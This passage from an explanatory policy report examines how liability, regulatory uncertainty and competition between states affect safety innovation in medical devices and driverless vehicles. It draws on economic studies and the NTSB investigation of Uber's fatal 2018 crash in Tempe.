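The *Riegel* ruling reduced makers' own liability. Gentry and McMichael (2020), in *Responses to Liability Immunization*, found that FDA approvals then rose in high-risk device categories relative to low-risk ones. Makers evidently consider expected lawsuits when they decide what to sell. Patients were not necessarily worse off, because a high-risk device such as a pacemaker can also save lives.

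In McGuire's 1988 survey of American firms, about as many reported that liability had led them to abandon products as reported that it had led them to make products safer. Abandoning a product can improve or reduce safety, depending on how dangerous it was compared with what customers used instead, and a count of abandoned products doesn't measure that. Firms that wanted lower damages also had a reason to emphasise the products they had given up.

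### Safer scanners after a scandal

Bad publicity can have a similar effect to a lawsuit. In October 2009 a Los Angeles medical centre disclosed that it had given more than 200 patients up to eight times the normal dose of radiation during brain scans. The *New York Times* published more than 20 articles on this and similar accidents over the next two years. Galasso and Luo's *Risk perception, tort liability, and emerging technologies*, published by Brookings, explains that hospitals had mostly misconfigured the scanners and that the courts cleared the manufacturers.

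The manufacturers still improved the scanners. Patent applications on radiation safety more than doubled between 2005–09 and 2010–15, relative to other technologies for the same kind of equipment. Companies added dose displays and warnings. They also revived an old method of constructing images that could cut the dose by 80–90% in some uses, although it was slower and its images looked different from those radiologists had trained on. Doctors had mainly wanted sharper images and faster scans before the scandal, but afterwards they were willing to give up some sharpness and speed for a lower dose.

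Large lawsuits also bring publicity, so some of the safety improvement that follows them may come from worried customers. Liability may still have been a motive in the scanner case, because the manufacturers could not be sure at first that they would win, and hospitals had their own legal reasons to buy scanners that made overdoses less likely. The largest companies, which responded fastest, had the most to lose in court and also the most sales to protect.

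### From hospital beds to robots

These studies measured how much companies or their customers stood to pay, or whether anyone had sued, but none measured legal uncertainty. A cap on malpractice damages lowers the average award, but it also makes awards more predictable, so the fall in patenting could reflect either change. In Rogers's study, the makers of released devices lost a legal protection that the courts had begun to question. Their liability rose, but the law that applied to them may have become clearer.

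Mass litigation combines high liability with uncertainty about what a court will require. Galasso and Luo found more safety research while cases were open and more new products once they had closed. The prospect of paying damages may have encouraged the research while the uncertainty delayed the products, but fear that a redesign would become evidence in court could produce the same pattern. Galasso and Luo explicitly warn that unsettled legislation can make safety features less worthwhile to develop, because firms may prefer to wait until the rules are clear.

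Few of the devices in these studies were robots. The types that the FDA released from review included hospital beds and ventilator tubing, and much of the mass litigation concerned implants. Courts can judge products like these against long experience and established standards. Surgical robots change quickly, and Galasso and Luo say this makes their makers easier targets for design-defect claims. It is also hard to tell whether the surgeon, the robot or both caused an injury. Hospitals may value an extra safety feature, but it may do little to protect the robot's maker in court. This resembles the worked example, in which scattered verdicts led the company to take too little care.

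The companies were different too. Galasso and Luo studied leading device firms, and Rogers found the largest improvements at companies with substantial assets. A start-up with one prototype and little money is more like the firms that responded least. It may also depend on suppliers that could leave the market if injured people sued them, as the makers of some implant materials did in the 1990s.

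Lawyers could not see the FDA's hidden reports, so those reports did not lead to lawsuits. The threat of lawsuits against device makers depended on the FDA requiring companies to report failures and publishing the reports. Where robot developers can keep their failures private, even strict liability may give them little to fear.

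## The case that the threat of lawsuits delays safer machines

Courts make companies pay for the harm their machines do, but companies receive nothing for the harm they prevent. A cyclist hit by a driverless car can sue, while a person who is alive because someone drunk took a robotaxi home instead of driving never learns of it and owes the robotaxi company nothing. A company may therefore postpone or abandon a machine that would have reduced injuries overall. On this view, if a machine is safer than what it replaces, or will become so with use, delaying it leads to more deaths.

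### From the driver to the maker

In *The Coming Collision Between Autonomous Vehicles and the Liability System*, Marchant and Lindor (2012) applied this argument to driverless cars before any were on sale. In a federal survey of 5,471 crashes, drivers were the main cause of 5,096 and vehicle faults of only 130. When a car drives itself, there is usually no driver to blame, so the maker becomes the most likely defendant. Suppose driverless cars had halved the number of crashes in that survey. About 2,700 would have remained, and the makers might have been held responsible for most of those instead of 130. They would be worse off even though the roads were much safer. They could raise prices to cover the cost, but Marchant and Lindor expect buyers to undervalue protection from future accidents and buy too few of the cars.

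A maker could try to defend itself by showing that its car was safer overall than a human driver. Marchant and Lindor doubt this would work, because under the risk-utility test a court compares the car with a slightly better version of itself. Engineers can prepare for the situations they foresee, so most crashes will come from the ones they missed. After a crash, the injured person's expert can nearly always describe a small change that would have prevented it. Its cost looks small compared with a death, although beforehand nobody knew which of countless possible changes would matter. Jurors may also be angrier when a safety device hurts someone than when an ordinary product does. For example, General Motors lost a case over passenger airbags that failed to inflate in a collision with a lorry. The jury awarded $18.5 million, even though federal rules did not yet require those airbags.

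Airbags became standard equipment despite such verdicts, partly because the government came to require them. The example shows that a safety feature can attract lawsuits, but not that lawsuits keep it off the market. Marchant and Lindor were predicting what car makers would do and had no example of a company that had abandoned a driverless car. They also concede that a law protecting makers from lawsuits would weaken the incentive to keep making small safety improvements.

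In *Autonomous Vehicles and Liability*, Marchant and Bazzi (2020) still called manufacturers' worries about liability one of the greatest obstacles to faster deployment. Brookings called the worries legitimate but did not think they had to delay the cars.

### What a delay might cost

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, researchers at the American policy institute RAND, estimated how many more people would die if driverless cars were delayed. Their report, *The Enemy of Good*, compares road deaths if the cars go on sale when they are slightly better than human drivers with deaths if they have to be nearly perfect first. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) summarises two of their scenarios.

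In the first scenario, Americans can buy a driverless car in 2020 that is 10% safer than the average human driver. The cars are about 90% safer by 2035, cover 80% of all miles driven after 40 years, and save 1.1 million lives by 2070. In the second, regulators insist on near-perfection, so sales start in 2040. Adoption is then faster, with the cars covering 80% of miles after 30 years. But they save only 580,000 lives by 2070, about 520,000 fewer than in the first scenario. Kalra and Groves ran 500 scenarios, and early introduction saved more lives over the long term in all of them and in the near term in most.

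These figures are a forecast from 2017, and consumers could not buy such a car in 2020. Reason Foundation recalls other failed predictions, including one that human driving might be a crime by 2020. The estimates also depend on Kalra and Groves's assumption that cars in wide use would improve much faster than small test fleets because they would encounter more roads and more kinds of weather. If developers can learn as much from test fleets and simulation, delay does less harm.

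Nor did anyone have an accepted way to tell whether a car was 10% safer than a human driver. Deaths are rare per mile, so a regulator who approved a car at that margin could easily have approved one that was more dangerous. Kalra also warned that a public backlash after a crash could bring the whole industry to a halt, and thought the right moment to launch was probably somewhere between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. (Her husband was president of Nuro, a company developing autonomous vehicles. RAND says that neither he nor his employers influenced the work.)

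In the second scenario, a safety regulation delays the cars by 20 years. The calculation estimates the deaths from delay, whatever its cause, but it cannot show that lawsuits delay anything. A delay of one or two years would also lead to far fewer deaths than one of 20 years.

### A company that chooses its launch date

Kalra and Groves took the launch date as given. In *Smart Products*, Dawid and Muehlheusser (2020) modeled a company that chooses the date, and worked out how that choice changes with the company's liability.

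In the model, a single company can develop a driverless car, while other firms sell ordinary cars at cost. The company decides at each moment how much to spend on safety and, after launch, what price to charge. Its safety investment, x, adds to a stock of safety knowledge, S, which loses 7% of its value each year:

dS/dt = x − 0.07S

More knowledge means fewer accidents, although each addition helps less than the one before. With the figures that Dawid and Muehlheusser chose to represent the American car market, the number of accidents per driverless car per year is

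α(S) = 0.12 / (0.05 + S)

An ordinary car has 0.074 accidents a year, and each accident does $39,200 of damage on average.

Under strict liability, the company pays a share, β, of the damage from its cars' accidents, and the buyer is responsible for the rest. If β is zero, the company has no more liability than the makers of ordinary cars have today. Buyers take only part of their share into account when they choose a car, because they have insurance or could not afford to pay. A buyer responsible for the full $39,200 behaves as if the amount were about $22,000, and insurers or other people in the accident bear the rest.

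Liability matters in the model because buyers ignore some of the damage from an accident, while the company counts all of its share. When the company's share, β, rises from 0 to 0.29, the damage that the company and buyer together count rises from about $22,000 to about $29,000 per accident, and the car becomes harder to sell at a profit. If buyers counted all the damage, moving liability to the company would make no difference, because the company could raise its price by exactly the amount the buyer saved.

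The company launches as soon as the most eager buyer would pay enough to cover the company's costs. That buyer values a driverless car at $1,000 a year more than an ordinary one, and would also avoid about $1,600 a year in expected accident costs from the ordinary car. The company therefore launches when the driverless car's expected accident costs, as the company and buyer see them, fall to about $2,600 a year. If β is zero, they fall to that level at 0.12 accidents per car per year, because 0.12 accidents at $22,000 each cost about $2,600. If β is 0.29, the rate has to fall to 0.09. Stricter liability makes the first cars safer, but the company has to do more work before it can sell them.

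Stricter liability also changes how fast the company does that work. The company saves more money for each accident it prevents, and the total saving grows with the number of cars it sells. In the long run, when sales are high, it therefore spends more on safety and ends up with a safer car. Early on, when sales are low or zero, the saving is small, and the prospect of paying damages lowers the company's expected sales and profits, which gives it less reason to invest.

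With β at 0.29, the company launches after 7.3 years. By then, a company with no extra liability would have made its cars safer than ordinary ones, although its first cars would have crashed about 60% more often. Under the stricter rule, the company takes about 20 years to produce the safest car. If β is above 0.29, the company never develops the car.

Dawid and Muehlheusser then replace strict liability with a negligence rule. The company pays for all the damage if its car is below a set level of safety and for none if the car reaches it. Because reaching that level removes all its liability at once, the company invests faster to get there. A minimum safety standard that bans sales below the level has a very similar effect, because the company earns nothing from a car it cannot sell. Once the car qualifies, no extra liability holds back its sales. Either rule can do better than strict liability,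 as long as the level is not so high that it keeps useful cars off the road.

Neither rule improves safety in the long run. Once the company has met the standard, it keeps improving the car only because buyers will pay more for a safer one. By the formula above, the best negligence standard in the model allows about 0.085 accidents per car per year, 15% more than an ordinary car has. A regulator would struggle to defend that standard in public. Dawid and Muehlheusser quote Dieter Zetsche, then head of the car maker Daimler, who thought the public would not accept driverless cars even if they killed a tenth as many people as ordinary ones.

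### How far the model can be trusted

Dawid and Muehlheusser had no data on the cost of making a car safer, so they chose cost figures that would produce a cut-off somewhere between 0 and 1. The cut-off of 0.29 is therefore not an estimate of how much liability would stop driverless cars. The company develops the car even if it has to pay for all the damage when costs are low enough, and never develops it when they are high enough.

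The model has only one innovator, which can delay without losing the market. A company with rivals might launch sooner for fear of coming second. But competition would also reduce the profits that pay for its safety work, and rivals might copy what it learned, so adding rivals to the model could make the first cars better or worse.

The model divides liability only between the maker and the buyer. People like Jenifer Hanki, who neither made nor bought the car, appear only as part of the damage that buyers ignore. The model also has no separate software supplier or fleet owner. Waymo develops the driving system and owns the taxis, so if liability moved from the owner to the developer, the same company would often still pay. A large company is also less likely than a private motorist to ignore damages it might have to pay. For such a company, the delay that the model attributes to stricter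 liability could be much smaller. In Dawid and Muehlheusser's model, the company learns only by spending money. If cars instead improve mainly by driving, as Kalra and Groves assumed, delay might do more harm than the model suggests.

In the model, the company also knows the law exactly. A negligence rule speeds up its work because it knows how safe its machines must be to avoid liability. If that level is unclear, the company has no definite target to reach quickly, and its incentives depend on how courts decide individual cases. The model therefore supports a clear standard more than it supports low liability.

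### When a supplier stops selling

Medical implants provide evidence that liability has kept products from being developed. Many implants contain polymers, such as plastics and silicones, that implant makers buy from large chemical companies. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, patients whose implants had failed sued some of these suppliers as well as the implant makers. *When Does Product Liability Risk Chill Innovation?* (Galasso and Luo, 2022) used a difference-in-differences comparison to measure how patenting changed after the suppliers' risk of lawsuits rose. Patenting of implants fell sharply, but patenting of the polymers themselves did not change significantly.

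Suppliers could sell the same materials to many other industries, so dropping implant makers as customers would have cost them little and removed most of the risk. That would explain why their own research continued while their customers' research suffered. Congress later passed the Biomaterials Access Assurance Act, which protects most suppliers of implant materials from such lawsuits.

In Galasso and Luo's other study, firms introduced about 40% fewer new devices during mass litigation, but those firms mostly faced the lawsuits themselves. The implant study shows that liability can also stop work at companies further along the supply chain. The same could happen to a robot maker that buys its sensors or motors from a much larger company. But a fall in patents does not show whether patients lost safer implants or avoided dangerous ones.

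### Small aircraft with nobody to sue

If liability makes products safer, accidents might rise when a law removes it. The General Aviation Revitalization Act of 1994 let economists test this. According to Marchant and Lindor, Congress passed the act because lawsuits threatened to bankrupt much of the small-aircraft industry. The act stopped most lawsuits against the maker of a small aircraft once the aircraft was 18 years old.

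The economists Eric Helland and Alexander Tabarrok compared aircraft on either side of that age limit and found that accidents became less likely once the maker was exempt. They attribute this to owners and pilots taking more care when they and their families could no longer expect compensation from the maker.

This result is evidence against the idea that less liability must mean more accidents. It does not show how less liability affects design, because the maker had designed and sold each aircraft many years before the exemption began. Pilots can also do far more to prevent a crash than passengers in a driverless taxi, who can do almost nothing. The finding applies better to driver assistance, which a human must still supervise, and to robots whose owners are responsible for maintaining them.

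### Waiting for a regulator to decide what it wants

None of these studies separates the effect of unpredictable law from that of strict law. The closest measurement is of prior approval rather than lawsuits. In *Essays in the Economics of Health Care*, Stern (2014) examined 847 high-risk medical devices, such as pacemakers and heart valves, whose makers applied to the FDA between 1977 and 2007. Stern published a revised version of the study as *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty* (2017).

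The FDA spent 34% longer, or 7.2 more months, reviewing the first medical device of a new kind than reviewing the next one submitted after the first was approved. Among new drugs, earlier entrants got slightly faster reviews. Drug makers know roughly what evidence the FDA expects, because nearly all new drugs go through the same sequence of trials. Devices vary so much that the FDA often decides what evidence it wants during the review. In 2002, Acorn Cardiovascular thought it was close to approval for a device that shrinks enlarged hearts, but the FDA asked for a larger trial, which took three more years and cost $30 million.

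Stern tested whether first devices take longer to review simply because their technology is unfamiliar. The test used the FDA's product codes, which sometimes change when a device's design changes even though the agency already knows the technology. The FDA approved its first implantable defibrillator, a device that corrects dangerous heart rhythms, in 1984. Later versions with a different design received new codes, and the first device in a new code still had a longer review. Across heart devices, being first in a code added about five months, even after Stern accounted for whether the FDA had already approved something similar. Familiarity with the technology made no measurable difference, but the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a difference of several months.

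Stern also studied how review times changed after the FDA published its criteria for a type of device. The agency had received applications for five drug-coated stents, small tubes that hold arteries open, before it explained in 2008 how it would judge them. Average review times for such stents then fell from 15.4 months to 8.8. Across nine product codes, review times fell by about 40%, or 6.1 months.

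Only 15 of the 64 applications in this comparison came after the FDA published its criteria, and it may have written the criteria once it understood the devices well enough to review them faster anyway. Even so, both of Stern's tests suggest that companies lost months because neither they nor the FDA knew what a good application should contain.

Stern roughly estimates that a 7.2-month delay costs a company about 7% of the total expense of bringing a high-risk device to market. Companies short of money were less likely to be first with a new kind of heart device. Their share of first entrants was 25% to 52% lower than their share of later entrants. A well-funded company can wait for the regulator, but a small one may prefer to let another company go first. Stern could not count devices that companies gave up before approval, so the study may miss the most serious effects of uncertainty.

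The evidence from Europe has been weaker. According to *The European Medical Device Ecosystem*, a review of research on device regulation, the claim that slower assessment there reduces innovation rested until recently mostly on companies' own accounts. A 2026 economic model gives one reason to believe the companies. A patent runs from the date of filing, so a longer assessment leaves less time to sell the device without competition.

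Stern did not examine whether the longer reviews made devices safer, and some of the extra months may have gone into checks that patients would have wanted. In *Regulating Innovation with Uncertain Quality*, Grennan and Town (2020) compared device regulation in the United States and Europe and found that stricter American testing gave buyers valuable information about how well devices worked. They estimated that American requirements were close to the best balance between information and delay, and that Europe would gain from more testing. Stricter requirements do not benefit every device, since Rogers found no increase in severe adverse events after the FDA stopped requiring approval for many moderate-risk types. For high-risk machines, though, a regulator can shorten the wait and keep the tests by publishing its criteria early.

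## The case that developers move to places with fewer rules

A developer that does not want to wait for one regulator can look for another. Models like Calfee and Craswell's treat the law as fixed and predict how careful a company will be under it. But a company also chooses which law applies to it when it decides where to test and sell. Moving is worthwhile if it saves the company more in delay, paperwork and expected damages than it costs. Moving a small fleet of test cars costs little. Developers of drones and of Robodoc, an early surgical robot, tested abroad.

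States have reasons to encourage such moves. *Uber's Self-Driving Vehicle Tests Have Been Suspended by Arizona's Governor* (Korosec, 2018) describes Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, as favouring fewer regulations to attract companies and well-paid technology jobs. In Hawaii, Governor Ige (2017) set up a contact in his office to give companies testing self-driving cars "the highest level of attention and support". The host state gets the jobs, but its residents share the road with vehicles still in development. Critics fear that states will keep loosening their rules to match their neighbours'. But a company's freedom to leave also puts pressure on regulators to avoid needless delay.

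The clearest example among driverless cars is Uber's move to Arizona in December 2016. Fifteen months later one of its test cars killed a pedestrian, Elaine Herzberg. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates accidents, published its findings in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

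### A week in San Francisco

On 14 December 2016 Uber began picking up passengers in San Francisco in self-driving Volvo XC90s, with an employee at the wheel. It had offered a similar service in Pittsburgh since September. California required a permit for testing autonomous vehicles, and Uber had not applied for one. In its launch announcement, Uber acknowledged a "debate" about whether it needed a permit but said it had concluded that it did not. It also praised Pittsburgh, Arizona, Nevada and Florida for recognising that complex rules could slow innovation.

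California's rules covered cars that could drive without a human actively controlling or monitoring them, and the dispute was over whether Uber's cars fit that definition. In *Statement from Anthony Levandowski on Self-Driving in San Francisco*, Levandowski, who led Uber's self-driving work, argued that the cars still needed constant monitoring and so were legally no different from a Tesla with Autopilot, a driver-assistance system that needed no permit. He said Uber had asked the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) to explain the difference and had received no answer.

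Under Uber's reading of the law, hardly any company would have needed a testing permit, because California required a human to supervise the car during tests. Bryant Walker Smith, the law professor who commented on the Nilsson case, had followed the drafting of the law in 2012 and remembered people discussing this argument. According to the Associated Press' *Uber self-driving cars hit the streets of San Francisco* (2016), he thought that a lawyer could defend Uber's reading, but that the permits were "envisioned as a gateway" to putting self-driving cars on public roads.

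A permit cost $150, so the fee can hardly have been the obstacle. The company also had to show proof of insurance and agree that a human driver could take control. Permit holders had to report crashes and tell the state each year how often the automated system had disengaged, and Uber may have wanted to avoid this reporting. Levandowski called the dispute "an important issue of principle" about treating similar technologies alike.

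According to Quartz, someone filmed one of Uber's self-driving cars running a red light, and a bicycle group accused the company of knowingly introducing cars that made "right-hook turns", a leading cause of collisions with cyclists. The DMV and the state's attorney general threatened legal action. On 21 December the DMV revoked the registrations of 16 cars, and Uber ended the service. The next morning it loaded the cars onto trucks bound for Arizona (Somerville and Sage, 2016, *Uber takes self-driving cars to Arizona after California demands permit*). Arizona's governor, Doug Ducey, promised the company "open arms and wide open roads".

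It is less certain that California's decision caused the move. Uber had been working with the University of Arizona on mapping and optics since August 2015. It began testing on Arizona's public roads in August 2016, according to VOA News' *Emails Detail Arizona Governor's Relationship With Uber*. Kokalitcheva (2016), in *Uber's Self-Driving Cars Are Headed to This State*, could not establish whether Uber was reacting to California or had already planned to expand in Arizona, and the company declined to say.

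Uber later returned to California. In March 2017 it said it would follow the state's rules and apply for permits after all, according to Reuters' *Uber Wants a Permit to Restart Its Self-Driving Car Pilot in California* (2017). By the time of the fatal crash, it was testing in California, Pittsburgh and Toronto as well as Arizona. Arizona had given Uber somewhere to keep testing while its cars were off California's roads.

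Legal uncertainty helps explain why Uber launched without a permit, but it explains less well why Uber left. By 21 December Uber knew how the DMV interpreted the law and what a permit required, and it left because it would not accept the requirement.

### What Arizona required

Arizona advertised its lack of rules. The day Uber's cars left California, the Arizona Department of Transportation said in its *Statement on Uber relocating self-driving vehicle testing to Arizona* (2016) that the state required "no special permits or licensing" and hoped more companies would come.

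Ducey's executive order of August 2015 did set some conditions, which DeArman describes in *The Wild, Wild West*, a study of Arizona's policy. Only a developer's employees, contractors or other authorised people could operate the car. The operator had to monitor the car, be able to direct its movement if necessary, and hold a US driving licence. The owner had to show that it could pay for damage, up to an amount the state would set.

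The order did not require a company to apply for permission, submit a safety plan or report its results. It created an oversight committee, but the department described its job as working with companies to create "the most supportive environment possible" while promoting public safety. DeArman points out that the order also left open who would be liable after an accident and how the state would protect other people on the road. Uber avoided prior approval by going to Arizona, but gained no more certainty about liability.

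Ducey issued a second order on 1 March 2018, which made clear that a car did not need anyone behind the wheel. A company testing an empty car had to state in writing that the car met federal standards or had an exemption, could stop itself safely if its system failed, and satisfied registration and insurance rules. The company could send this statement up to 60 days after testing began, and the NTSB found that the state had no procedure for checking it. Companies that kept an operator in the car did not have to send a statement, so Uber never did. Randazzo reported for *The Republic* that, according to the order, about 600 automated cars were then on Arizona's roads.

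### The death of Elaine Herzberg

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car was driving itself along Mill Avenue in Tempe at about 44 miles per hour. Herzberg, who was 49, was pushing a bicycle across the road outside a crosswalk. The NTSB used the car's data to reconstruct how the automated driving system responded.

| Seconds before impact | What the system did |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg by radar and classified her as a vehicle |
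| 5.2 | Reclassified her as an unknown object and predicted that she would stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Alternated between "vehicle" and "unknown object" |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | Classified her as an unknown object partly in the car's lane and planned to steer around her |
| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle directly in the car's path, recognised an emergency and suppressed braking |
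| 0.2 | Sounded an alert and began to slow gradually |

The system predicted where an object would go partly from its earlier positions, but it stopped using those positions each time it changed the object's classification. It therefore kept treating Herzberg as a new object, often a stationary one, although she had been moving towards the car's lane throughout. It also could not assume that a pedestrian away from a crosswalk might intend to cross. Uber's cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, and its operators told investigators that they routinely met people crossing where they should not.

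Uber had limited emergency braking in two ways. When its own system recognised an emergency, it delayed braking for one second, because Uber worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently. The operator could take over during that second, but the system did not sound an alert when the delay began. After the delay, the car would brake as hard as its software allowed only if it could still avoid the collision. Otherwise it slowed gradually, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

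Uber had also switched off the Volvo's factory-fitted collision warning and automatic braking during tests, because their radar might have interfered with Uber's. Volvo's simulations suggested that these systems might have prevented the crash or made it less severe. In a British track test that recreated the conditions, a standard Volvo XC90 either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed.

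That left the operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and spent about a third of the trip looking down. The NTSB calculated that full braking within 3.5 seconds of the first detection would have stopped the car in time. Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and one to record unusual events. The company then gave both jobs to one person, which let it run more cars.

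Uber filmed its operators but rarely checked the recordings. Between April 2017 and February 2018, it caught 18 operators breaking its ban on using phones. It dismissed nine and retrained the others. Uber therefore had evidence that operators were not always watching the road. Its self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no manager working solely on the risks of road testing, and no formal safety plan.

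### Whom the investigators blamed

The NTSB, which does not decide legal liability, named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause of the crash. Prosecutors later charged her. The Board found that Uber had contributed by assessing risks poorly, supervising its operators badly and doing too little about complacency, people's tendency to stop paying attention to a machine that seldom fails. It attributed these failures to the company's inadequate safety culture. It also found that Herzberg, whose blood contained methamphetamine, had contributed by crossing outside a crosswalk, as had Arizona's transport department by not overseeing testing sufficiently.

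The Board also criticised the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which sets federal standards for cars, though it did not list the agency among the causes. NHTSA had published guidance on 12 aspects of safety and invited developers to submit assessments of their own work, but it did not require the assessments or evaluate those it received. Only 16 companies had taken part, while 62 held testing permits in California. The Board recommended that NHTSA require and evaluate the assessments. It asked Arizona to require a plan for managing crash risks and inattentive operators, and to have experts review the plan before testing began.

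Such a review might have exposed the weaknesses in Uber's operation, but a permit alone might not have. California required trained operators, active monitoring and earlier tests in controlled conditions, but the NTSB describes no requirement there for a second operator or working emergency brakes. Uber was also testing in California when Herzberg died. Pennsylvania came closer to addressing the problem in guidance it published four months after the crash, which called for either a second operator or extra training for tests above 25 miles per hour. Officials there told investigators that the Tempe crash had strongly influenced them.

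### What Uber changed

Uber stopped road tests everywhere the day after the crash. Ducey suspended Uber's testing in Arizona a week later, and the company closed its Tempe operation in May. It resumed road tests in December 2018 on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, at no more than 25 miles per hour and with two people in each car.

By then Uber had removed the one-second delay and allowed the system to brake hard even when it could not avoid a collision. The software now kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and accounted for pedestrians crossing between junctions. Uber also changed the frequency of its radars so that Volvo's emergency braking could stay on, which suggests Uber could have solved the interference problem before the crash. When Uber simulated the crash with the new software, the car recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original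 impact and braked in time. However, Uber ran the simulation itself, and its engineers had already studied the accident closely.

The company also added a camera system that sounded a chime and notified a supervisor if an operator looked away for several seconds. It created a separate safety department under an experienced manager and began building a formal safety management system, which it expected to take four to five years.

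The law required little of this. Pennsylvania's permits were voluntary, though all six companies testing there had one, and the state did not ask for a second operator at 25 miles per hour. Arizona had not changed its testing rules by the time the NTSB reported in November 2019. Uber became more careful after a death, worldwide publicity and the loss of much of its freedom to test. Its record cannot show how much each of these mattered.

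### Waymo under the same rules

Like Uber, Alphabet took self-driving cars to Arizona, earlier in 2016, after a dispute with California over whether test cars needed a steering wheel, brake pedals and a licensed driver, according to Quartz. By March 2018 its subsidiary Waymo was running cars there with nobody behind the wheel. Arizona had recently given Waymo a permit to operate a ride service, according to Smart Cities Dive.

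Uber chose to remove its second operator and switch off Volvo's automatic emergency braking, neither of which Arizona's order required. DeArman treats a second person in the car as an industry standard that Uber failed to follow. Under lenient rules, each company decided how careful to be, and a state that didn't review test programmes could not tell a well-run one from a badly run one until something went wrong.

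Waymo's presence does not prove that it was more careful, however. The NTSB investigated Uber's practices but did not do a similar study of Waymo's. Deaths are so rare per mile that one company's fatal crash and another's clean record would, by themselves, be weak evidence of which was more careful. The stronger evidence that Uber was careless comes from its design choices and poor supervision.

Smart Cities Dive noted that Arizona and California both had well-maintained roads and mild weather, which suited early test cars. A company might have gone to Phoenix even if Arizona's laws had been identical to California's.

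### Driverless trucks in Texas and California

Competition between states has since extended to heavy trucks. Jenkins (2026), in *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules*, reports that states are setting the rules in the absence of federal regulations. The industry argues that driverless trucks will save lives and ease a shortage of drivers, while critics expect them to endanger other road users and take jobs.

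California began allowing tests of autonomous trucks on public roads only in April 2026 (Herger, 2026, *US Drivers’ Union Sues California DMV About Autonomous Truck Regulation*). Companies can now apply for permits to test heavy driverless trucks and later to deploy them. In early August the Teamsters, a union that represents truck drivers, sued to have the new rules repealed. Days later the state issued its first truck permits to the developers Aurora and Kodiak (Popa, 2026, *California's first self-driving trucks are already testing*).

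The lawsuit creates a new kind of uncertainty for these companies, because a court could strike down the rules that now allow them to test. The case may also leave the next governor to weigh workers' concerns against a priority of the technology industry, according to *Teamsters sue California over self-driving truck rules* (DiFeliciantonio, 2026). Making the trucks safer would not settle a dispute about jobs, so it offers only limited protection against this risk.

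While California opened its roads to trucks, Texas tightened its rules for autonomous vehicles through a 2025 law that took effect in late May 2026. Operators now need an onboard camera and authorisation from the state's motor vehicle department, according to ABC13 Houston's *New state law aims to create safety guidelines for autonomous vehicles* (2026). The department can restrict, suspend or revoke an authorisation, and the public can file complaints. Arizona kept closer to its original approach. In 2021 it wrote much of Ducey's 2018 order into law, according to a timeline in the Arizona Department of Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Testing and Operating in the State of Arizona*.

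Texas introduced prior approval, which it would have had no reason to do if states were simply competing to have the fewest rules. Competition more easily explains California's change, since a ban on truck tests gives developers a reason to go elsewhere. But the timing alone does not show that lawmakers were trying to win companies back, because California may have waited until it thought the technology was ready.

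### Comparing the states

By January 2019, California had issued permits to 62 companies to test autonomous vehicles, even though its rules were among the more demanding. This counts against the stronger version of the relocation argument, which holds that demanding states will lose their developers. Many developers evidently thought access to the state was worth the paperwork. Only Waymo also had permission to test there without anyone in the car, so the rules may have had more influence on where companies did driverless testing.

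It is harder to establish whether lenient states had more crashes. In 2019 the NTSB reported that no comprehensive study had used safety data to examine how well state regulations worked. Counting states with and without rules would have been misleading. By June of that year 29 states had some policy on testing and 21 had none, but the 29 included Arizona, which was lenient.

The public figures did not allow a fair comparison either. California counted permits and Arizona's order gave a count of cars, but neither figure shows how many miles the cars drove. California collected reports of disengagements, but critics cited by the NTSB warned that a company could improve its figures by letting the software stay in control in riskier situations. Records were still uneven in June 2026, when Austin had a public dashboard of incidents involving autonomous vehicles and Houston, in the same state,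 had none.

Even with better records, comparisons between states could still mislead because companies choose where to test. Lenient states could look unusually dangerous if they attract the least prepared developers, or unusually safe if they attract those closest to launch, whatever effect their rules have. The new Texas law may allow a better test because it changed the rules for companies already operating there. Researchers could use a difference-in-differences design to compare the change in Texas's crash rate with the change in a state whose rules stayed the same, if both states have reliable counts of crashes and miles from before May 2026.

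## Whether law or technology set the pace of driverless cars

The slow arrival of driverless taxis in Arizona suggests that permits were not the main obstacle. From August 2015 a company could test self-driving cars there without applying for a permit. Waymo began running some cars near Phoenix with nobody behind the wheel in late 2017, but it did not open driverless rides to the general public until October 2020.

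Those five years support the sceptical view that law mattered less than either its defenders or its critics claim, because the cars were not ready. But Arizona had removed only the permit requirement. A company would still have kept operators in its cars if it feared lawsuits or doubted its software, and the launch date alone is not enough to tell which motive applied.

### Legal unless forbidden

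Google began testing self-driving cars in California in 2009, when no state had a law about them. John Markoff revealed the project in the *New York Times* in October 2010. By then the cars had driven 140,000 miles with occasional human control, but only 1,000 miles without any. Google's researchers reasoned that the tests were legal because a person in the driver's seat could override the software, and a lawyer at California's motor vehicle department agreed.

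In *Automated Vehicles Are Probably Legal in the United States* (2012), Bryant Walker Smith started from the principle that the law permits whatever it does not prohibit, then looked for prohibitions. The 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic, which binds the United States, requires every vehicle to have a driver who can control it at all times. Smith thought a human able to intervene would probably satisfy this requirement. Federal vehicle standards did not generally rule out automated driving either. State traffic codes posed more difficulty because they were written for licensed humans using human judgment. New York required drivers to keep a hand on the wheel, and it was unclear how a duty to drive "prudently" applied to software.

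Smith's argument was strongest for cars in which a person could still take over. It did not settle who would pay after a crash, which remained a separate problem for companies.

Although no law prohibited its driverless cars, Google lobbied Nevada for a law on them, which the state passed in June 2011. The law made clear that the cars could legally use Nevada's roads, but it also required a licence for testing, which no earlier law had done. Nevada licensed a Google Toyota Prius for testing in May 2012. More than eight years then passed before Waymo's public launch in Phoenix, and doubt about whether the cars were legal at all can explain very little of that time.

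### The bills of 2017 to 2021

Google's Prius had ordinary controls, but a company that wanted to sell a car without a steering wheel needed an exemption from federal standards. NHTSA could exempt at most 2,500 vehicles per manufacturer each year. The first SELF DRIVE Act, which the House passed in September 2017, would have raised that limit in steps to 100,000 and barred states from regulating the design or performance of automated cars. But unlike FDA approval of a high-risk medical device, the bill would have preserved claims under common law, the judge-made rules behind most negligence and product-liability suits.

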